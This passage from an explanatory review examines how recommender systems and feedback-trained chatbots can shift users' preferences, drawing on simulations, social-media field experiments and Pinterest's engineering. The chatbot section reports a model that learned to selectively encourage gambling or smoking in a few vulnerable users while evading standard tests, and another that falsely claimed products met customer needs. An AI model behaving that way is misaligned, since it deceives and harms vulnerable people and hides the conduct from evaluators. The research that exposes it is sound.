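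The choice rule is a strong assumption, because different preferences can produce the same choices if people choose in different ways. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring preferences would be too difficult without some such assumption. A platform could at least detect a bad rule, because the rule would predict choices badly.

### Recommenders with and without a penalty

They then trained myopic recommenders, with a discount factor of 0, and long-horizon ones, with a discount factor of 0.99. They gave every recommender three scores based on the items that users actually picked. The first, engagement, values each item by the user's preferences at that moment. The other two use her initial preferences and her "natural" preferences, meaning those she would have had by then if she had received random slates.

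The unpenalised recommenders maximise engagement alone. The penalised ones maximise the sum of all three scores with equal weights, so the penalty is the loss of reward when a user's choices no longer suit her initial or natural self. These are the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

| Items rated by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
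|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' preferences most of the way to the region around 270°. The items these users picked had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences towards the same region, but much less.

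The penalised long-horizon recommender has the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum, so this mainly shows that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as slightly lower, but the drop is 2.21 from 7.49, or about 30%, which a platform might not consider slight. It leaves the penalised long-horizon recommender with less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one.

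In the last column, users' choices also suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the recommender was apparently serving the preferences they started with. Under the penalty, slates can still affect reward by changing users' preferences, because those preferences still determine what users pick. The recommender therefore gains by keeping preferences near the two baselines. Krueger and colleagues had warned that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, and that removing the incentive is often preferable because people also change through good arguments and evidence.

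### The random baseline and the learned model

The natural preferences are those that users develop under a random recommender. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and fully controlled how her own tastes developed. No data on such a person exist, so they use random slates, which at least are not chosen to serve any aim. A random feed still influences people, and here it moves users towards 80°, the nearer of the two peaks. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender moves them the other way, which explains its score of −1.09.

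The random baseline was also unusually easy to estimate in this experiment. Half of the log came from a policy that showed the random slate 80% of the time, so the network's training data included many histories close to the ones it had to predict. The researchers chose this setup to represent a platform that has already deployed something similar to its safe policy. A platform without such data would have to extrapolate further.

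All the figures so far come from training on the simulated users themselves, which a real platform could do only by experimenting on people. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training on the learned user model, and also used that model to estimate the scores. The next table compares the actual sum of the three scores with the estimated sum.

| Long-horizon recommender | Trained on | Actual sum | Estimated sum |
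|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model was good enough for training. The penalised recommender trained on it scored 15.52 with the simulated users, close to the 16.05 of the one trained directly on those users. The estimates also put both penalised recommenders far ahead of both unpenalised ones, which is the ranking a platform would most need.

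The estimates were fairly accurate for the recommenders that stayed close to the baselines, but much too favourable for those that moved people furthest. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated score by natural preferences was 1.48, while the actual score was −1.83. This is probably because such a recommender takes users into states that rarely appear in the log. A platform that used the learned model only to compare two policies might choose well, but one that approved any policy above a fixed score could approve the wrong one. The comparison leaves out the myopic recommenders, so it does not show whether the learned model would have ranked them above the unpenalised long-horizon one.

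Carroll and colleagues state that they chose the setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings need not have this property. They built in a profitable peak at 270° and users who are willing to move and cannot ignore a slate. In this setting, a standard algorithm found the profitable change within short interactions, and a penalty based on estimates prevented most of it. The simulation cannot show how often a system could gain in this way from changing real users.

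### Advisers that learn from their users' ratings

Like a recommender system, a chatbot that gives advice chooses what to show a person, and its developers may train it on that person's reaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when that reaction is a poor guide to the person's interests. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the top sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the bottom sixteenth as examples to avoid.

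In one setting, the chatbot acts as a therapist for people tempted to return to habits such as gambling or smoking. Some of the simulated users are "gameable", meaning they rate a reply highly if it encourages the habit. The others prefer honest advice. The chatbot sees background notes about each person, which imply that the gameable users are gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others make their own decisions.

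Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the habit with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some invented ratings show how this can happen even when gameable users are rare. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 8, while gameable users rate it 4 and rate encouragement 8. Giving everyone good advice then gets an average rating of 7.92, and encouraging only the gameable 2% raises it to 8. The gain is only 0.08, but nothing in the training opposes it, because ordinary users never see the harmful replies. Ordinary tests may miss the behaviour for the same reason. With 2% of users gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

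The result depends on how well the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. The background notes made this easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with gameable users making up half the population. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to single out the gameable users faster than it had from signs of gullibility.

When both groups opened the conversation in the same way, the chatbot had to tell them apart by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. If those rates held in a population with 2% gameable users, about 13 in 14 harmful conversations would involve people who disliked the advice, and training would discourage the behaviour. Williams and colleagues, however, expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users.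 The 2% finding therefore applies to chatbots with a reliable cue to who is gameable, such as a stored profile or a memory of past conversations.

The therapist chatbot exploits a weakness that the person already has, and its reward is the rating of that same reply, so this is not quite user tampering. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people.

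Another of their settings comes closer, because the chatbot influences a decision in order to get a better rating later. A user is undecided about, say, trying online bingo, and the chatbot's reply affects whether they do it. The simulated experience is always pleasant, and the user's next rating reflects that. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that pleasant results from harmful choices are unrealistic. They also treated every user in this setting as gameable, so it does not test whether the chatbot would single anyone out.

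Chatbots can also mislead people who have no special weakness. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. The shopping chatbot could see the features of three products, and the customer could learn about them only by asking. A larger language model played the customer and judged the service.

When simulated customers judged the service straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of their purchases fell, eventually below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. When the customer instead judged the service after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement, the chatbot learned to admit that none of the televisions qualified.

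Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in these two ways. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgements regretted their decision 64% of the time, compared with 23% for the other chatbot, although both groups were about equally satisfied before they learned how their purchase had turned out. The study did not separate customers who are easy to mislead from those who are hard to mislead, so it shows a general tendency to raise false hopes but does not test whether the chatbot targets the easily misled.

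Even when the customer sees the outcome before giving a rating, the chatbot's claims still affect what she believes, her beliefs affect what she buys, and the purchase affects her rating. But a false belief now tends to lower the rating. In this setting, the reward improved because it took account of a later event.

### Where the findings on myopic training diverge

In all these experiments, systems with short horizons could affect their users, and in both recommender simulations, users changed more when training took later results into account. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the extra change came from a discount factor of 0.99. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, it came from a selection step around a myopic learner, so an engineer who checked only the learner's own objective would have missed it.

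Krueger and colleagues regard myopia as a useful way to hide an incentive but worry that it is hard to achieve in practice. Carroll and colleagues find that even true myopia is not enough, because their myopic recommender still moved people towards 270°. The two positions are compatible, as in the clickbait example, because the circle simulation also counts shifts that are only a by-product of seeking immediate engagement.

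For the chatbots, a short horizon offered little protection. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and in the therapy setting the reward for harmful encouragement came immediately, so a system that optimized only immediate reward could still learn to give it. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as the methods improve. Their experiments neither support nor refute that expectation.

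A longer horizon can also reduce harm if the objective is right. Under the penalised objective, the long-horizon recommender kept users' choices much closer to their initial preferences than the myopic one did, scoring 6.21 against 3.61. Planning ahead lets a recommender avoid slates that would later move the user away from the baselines, whereas a myopic one optimises only the score of the current choice.

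## Evidence from real users and deployed recommenders

Researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed, and the theorems concern recommenders that follow an optimal policy. Experiments on social media can test whether real people change as those rules assume. It is harder to find out how close deployed systems come to an optimal policy, but operators' papers describe how far ahead their systems plan and what they learn from.

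### The experiment behind the polarisation rule

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, articles from the other side push partisans further towards their own. They describe this as replicating "a known cause of opinion shift in social media users". The evidence for it comes from a Twitter experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group from each party $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups on the other side. The researchers did not tell participants what it would contain. Participants could earn up to $18 more by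 answering weekly questions about the messages.

Before and after the month, participants rated ten statements about policy on a seven-point scale, where higher scores are more conservative. The table gives the estimated effect of the account and the number of people in each group.

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the offer | +0.12 (316 people) | −0.02 (416) |
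| Followed the account all month | +0.19 (181) | −0.04 (271) |
| Answered some of the weekly questions correctly | +0.31 (121) | −0.05 (211) |
| Answered all of them correctly | +0.60 (53) | −0.14 (66) |

All four Republican estimates are statistically significant, and none of the Democratic ones is. The Republican effects range from 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations.

The effect seems to grow as people pay more attention, but much of that growth comes from the estimation method. The method assumes that the offer changed nobody outside the group in question, so as the group shrinks, it divides roughly the same total effect among fewer people. An average effect of 0.12 over 316 people becomes 0.31 each if only 121 of them changed. The safest figure is therefore 0.12, and 0.60 holds only if the account changed 53 attentive people and no one else.

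The experiment supports the simulation less than the phrase "known cause" suggests. The left-leaning readers in the earlier break-even calculation correspond to the Democrats, for whom Bail and colleagues found no reliable change. The experiment also measured survey answers, whereas the simulated rule raises the chance that readers click on articles from their own side, and a recommender gains only from clicks. The account in the experiment sent out about 700 messages in a month, far more than the 12 opposing articles that raised a reader's chance of clicking from 0.40 to 0.72 in the break-even calculation.

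Bail and colleagues warn that people might ignore such messages if nobody paid them to follow the account. They also could not identify what caused the effect, which might have come from seeing more politics of any kind or from resenting the prominent people whose messages the account passed on.

Another field experiment had a more encouraging result. Levy (2021), as summarised in *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021), encouraged Facebook users to subscribe to the pages of conservative or liberal news outlets. Participants engaged with news from the other side, and their affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one, fell. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that the experiment lasted two months and notes that the opposing views came from news outlets,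 a difference that may matter. *Perspective-taking* also describes a survey experiment in which the source of the message mattered. Opposing views from experts widened disagreement, while the same kind of message from celebrities did not affect people's willingness to change their minds.

*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) presents a model that could fit both field results. Simulated people may move towards or away from the views they encounter, and more contact with the other side increases polarisation only if moving away predominates. The match with the Twitter experiment is tentative because the model treats both sides alike, so it cannot explain why only Republicans moved.

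### Experiments that changed the feed itself

Bail and colleagues added one account to what people saw, and later experimenters altered the recommendations. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) worked with Meta to demote posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Liu, Hu and colleagues (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and varied the slant of its recommendations. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) worked without X's help, paying people to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts a person follows, newest first.

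| Experiment | Participants | Duration | Change | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | Three months | About a third less content from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube-like site | Nearly 9,000 | One viewing session | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Limited |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | 1,206 | Seven weeks | From chronological to algorithmic feed | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
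| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | 3,759 | Seven weeks | From algorithmic to chronological feed | None detected |

In a Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, like-minded sources supplied 54% of what the control group saw and 36% of what the treated group saw. The posts that replaced like-minded ones came mostly from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed. The researchers measured eight outcomes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity, and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more in any of them.

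This result is compatible with models in which people grow fonder of what they see. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, an item the user is indifferent to does not change her preferences, so replacing some liked items in her feed with neutral ones leaves an established taste unchanged. The experiment shows that reducing like-minded content for three months does little, but it cannot show how that content affected people when they first saw it. The researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it to limit possible harm to participants.

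About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. After seven weeks, 25% of the chronological-feed users who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. The algorithm also raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It did not measurably change which party they supported or how they felt about the two parties. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in any attitude.

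Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who leave the algorithm still follow the same accounts, so they keep seeing much of the same content. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Gauthier and colleagues summarise, also replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on attitudes.

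Persistence matters for the incentive because a shift that lasts without further intervention by the recommender increases its reward more. The evidence for persistence is indirect, however. Nobody measured the long-standing users before they started using the algorithm, so it may have changed them little, which would leave little to undo during seven weeks without it. Gauthier and colleagues also concede that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in unmeasured ways that affect their reactions.

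Hostility in a feed may matter more than the feed's political balance. In the experiment reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of 35 posts as X's algorithmic feed loaded. Software identified the political posts, and the researchers moved those expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. This altered affective polarisation, although an expert cautions in a comment from Science Media Centre Spain that the effects are short-term and were measured during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election.

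### Do people move towards what they like?

Planning ahead matters most if the content that changes people is content they dislike, but the X experiment suggests that content they like can change them. The effects seem to come from Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in their feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%. People apparently moved towards content they were already inclined to agree with. This is part of the pattern that Dean and Morgenstern assume, but it conflicts with the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, where liked content leaves tastes unchanged. The sample was too small to test reliably for differences between groups, and the experiment covered only one platform in one summer. Still, it is the clearest evidence of a deployed feed changing opinions, and it suggests a kind of influence that needs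 no planning. The main evidence for influence that does need planning still comes from the Republicans on Twitter.

### What a small average effect means for the incentive

Effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation are small, but how much a recommender could gain from them depends on how long they last and how they are distributed across users, which a short experiment may not reveal.

Suppose each commentary article in the news app raises the reader's chance of clicking on the next one by only 0.002. After 20 articles, that chance has risen from 0.200 to 0.240. If the effect lasts, always showing commentary overtakes always showing local news in total expected clicks at the 302nd article, which a reader who sees ten articles a day reaches in about a month. If instead 1% of the accumulated effect wears off with each article, her chance of clicking on commentary is 0.236 after 20 articles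 and never passes 0.4, so local news, at 0.5, stays better however far ahead the app plans. A 20-article experiment would therefore have to distinguish 0.236 from 0.240 to show whether the incentive exists.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes the YouTube-like experiments. Participants saw a first video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose from four recommendations at a time, for up to five videos. They watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The choice of algorithm changed what people watched and for how long, but hardly changed their opinions. The researchers state that their design does not address long-term exposure or particularly susceptible groups, so YouTube could still radicalise people.

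The average effect can also be small when a few users change a lot. Suppose that one reader in 50 responds to commentary as strongly as the original reader of the news app, whose chance of clicking rises by 0.2 per article up to 0.8, and that the other 49 never change. If an experiment showed everyone ten commentary articles, the average chance of a click would rise from 0.200 to 0.212. An app that had to show everyone the same feed would show local news, which gets 5.0 clicks per reader over ten articles, against about 2.1 for commentary. An app that could identify the susceptible reader would show commentary only to her, and would gain 1.8 clicks without losing any from the others. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to do something similar when only 2% of simulated users were gameable.

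The Facebook experiment makes it less likely, but still possible, that a small group of users is much easier to influence than the rest. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant differences in effect by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy or earlier exposure to like-minded sources. But an average change below 0.12 standard deviations could still mean that one person in 20 moved by two standard deviations and nobody else moved. Surveys might not ask about the trait that distinguishes those people, but a recommender might still detect it from a long record of their clicks.

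### Long-term optimisation in practice

The theorem about long horizons assumes a recommender that finds the best policy over as many steps as it takes. Operators have reasons to look further ahead. Carroll and colleagues report, for example, that YouTube wanted to avoid clickbait. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest's engineers address a related concern. It cites earlier work suggesting that systems trained on short-term signals show people increasingly similar content and discourage them from returning.

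Wang and colleagues' ideal objective is a discounted sum, over all recommendations, of whether the user comes back within some period after each one. They do not train on it directly because returns are rare and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation brought someone back. Reinforcement learning is designed for delayed rewards, but they consider it difficult to deploy because it needs a great deal of interaction data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may not suit both a home feed and a search page.

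They use substitute rewards that arrive sooner. When a user enlarges a Pin and goes on to browse related ones, the original recommendation earns credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow until the session ends. A discount factor reduces the credit with each step after the first. If the factor were 0.9 and each action counted as 1, the recommendation would earn 0.81 + 0.66 = 1.47 when a user saved the third Pin after it and downloaded the fifth. There is a separate penalty when the user enlarges an image and leaves it within a second (half a second for less active users) without doing anything valuable afterwards. The penalty works against clickbait without waiting weeks for a loss of trust to appear.

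To choose the substitutes, the engineers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change. Skimming many topics was associated with a lower chance of it, after controlling for how much each person had seen. These are correlations, so people who save many images might have come back anyway, and a recommender that persuades others to save more may not bring them back.

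The engineers pair each logged recommendation with what the same user did later that day, and train the ranking models to predict how much credit the recommendation gets for that later behaviour. In one common arrangement, an item's score is a weighted sum of such predictions, some about immediate actions and some about later ones. The engineers tune the weights separately, aiming to improve measures of retention while keeping immediate engagement steady.

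### Could such a system find the exploit?

A one-day horizon may be long enough for user tampering, because a person can see hundreds of items in a day and the news app needed only five articles. The system could learn to exploit changes that happen within a session, such as a growing curiosity about one subject. The horizon does exclude slow change. If today's Pins alter someone's tastes over a month, the same-day credit misses most of the benefit.

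The rule for choosing weights further restricts the system. Tampering through disliked content requires giving up clicks at first, and weights that keep immediate engagement constant allow little such loss. But the restriction applies only to average engagement, so gains from other users could offset lost clicks from a few. It also doesn't restrict influence through content that people already like.

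Learning from logs also fails to meet the theorem's assumption of an optimal policy, which accounts for the real effects of every action. A log records only what followed the recommendations that earlier systems made. If people in the mood to explore tend to enlarge pictures of gardens, the model may attribute their long sessions to the pictures rather than the mood. It can learn that a sequence of items changes people only if enough users have seen that sequence and the logs show how those users differed beforehand. Retraining on new logs can spread a profitable change step by step, as it did in the news app, but only starting from a gain that an earlier log already contained.

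Another stage of selection works over a longer period. Wang and colleagues test changes to the home feed on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks, and measure successful sessions, time spent and the number of active users. If people stay in the same test group throughout, this month-long selection can favour a recommender for having changed its users, even though its training counted only one day.

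One launch shows that testing at this stage can reveal delayed effects. The engineers first applied the one-second penalty to everybody, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. Longer measurement then showed that less active users were returning less often, so the engineers gave them a different threshold and tested again. The tests can also detect small gains, whatever their cause. The reward for deeper sessions raised the number of successful sessions by 0.36% and the number of weekly active users by about 0.1%.

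Pinterest also deliberately rewards a kind of influence. An item gets extra weight in training if the user engages with it and it lies outside their established interests. Wang and colleagues argue that retention depends partly on helping people build connections to new uses of the platform. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. If this changes what people like, it fits the definition of user tampering, because the purpose is to get them to return. If it only shows them things they would have liked anyway, it does not, and engagement figures are not enough to tell which is happening. Either way, engineers openly chose the aim, rather than an algorithm discovering it.

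One company's paper is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to integrate recommenders that use reinforcement learning, and these may plan differently from that company's.

### Telling sought influence from a side effect

The change in opinions on X does not show that its algorithm had learned to change users. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, against 2,800 in the chronological feed, so an algorithm optimized for immediate engagement could have produced the same political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. A third possible explanation is that the recommender had learned to increase its reward by making users more conservative. The survey results would look the same under all three.

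To test whether changed users are worth more to the platform, researchers could randomly assign people to two recommenders for some weeks, then give everyone an identical feed and compare their engagement. Any remaining difference would come from changes in the users or in what the platform had recorded about them. Its size and rate of decay would give the gain and the fading needed for the break-even calculation. The X experiment measured engagement while people were using different feeds, so its increase of 0.14 standard deviations combines the effect of more engaging posts with that of any change in the people who saw them. A browser extension like the one that reranked X's posts could show everyone the identical feed without the platform's help.

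That test would show that influencing users benefits the system, but a system can benefit from a change without having learned to cause it. To find out what training contributed, an operator could train two recommenders on the same log, one with credit for later actions and one without, and survey the opinions or tastes of people assigned to each. Some of Pinterest's tests already compare rankers this way, but their published outcomes concern engagement. The two versions would have to predict immediate clicks equally well, because a more accurate recommender shifts people faster in any case. A larger shift under the version that counts later actions would show that counting them increases influence. The extra influence could still be a by-product, for instance because longer sessions expose people to more of everything.

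Ruling that out requires something close to the comparison with users who cannot change. On a live platform, the operator could fit a model of how users change, train one recommender against it and another against a copy in which tastes stay fixed, and compare their recommendations. The test would depend on the accuracy of the fitted model, and in simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022), estimates from such a model were least reliable for the recommenders that changed users most. Reassigning users daily, the live counterpart of context swapping, requires no such model. But in the news service that Krueger and colleagues simulated, swapping mainly slowed learning, so a smaller shift might only mean a worse recommender.

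An engineer can also look for recommendations that sacrifice immediate engagement. If a ranker adds up separate predictions, its logs can show which items were recommended only because of the prediction about later actions. If these items go mostly to people whose tastes are still open to change, and stop once those tastes have changed, the pattern is hard to explain as a by-product. The absence of this pattern proves much less, because a recommender that changes people with content they already enjoy sacrifices no immediate engagement. The X experiment suggests that feeds may more often change opinions this way.
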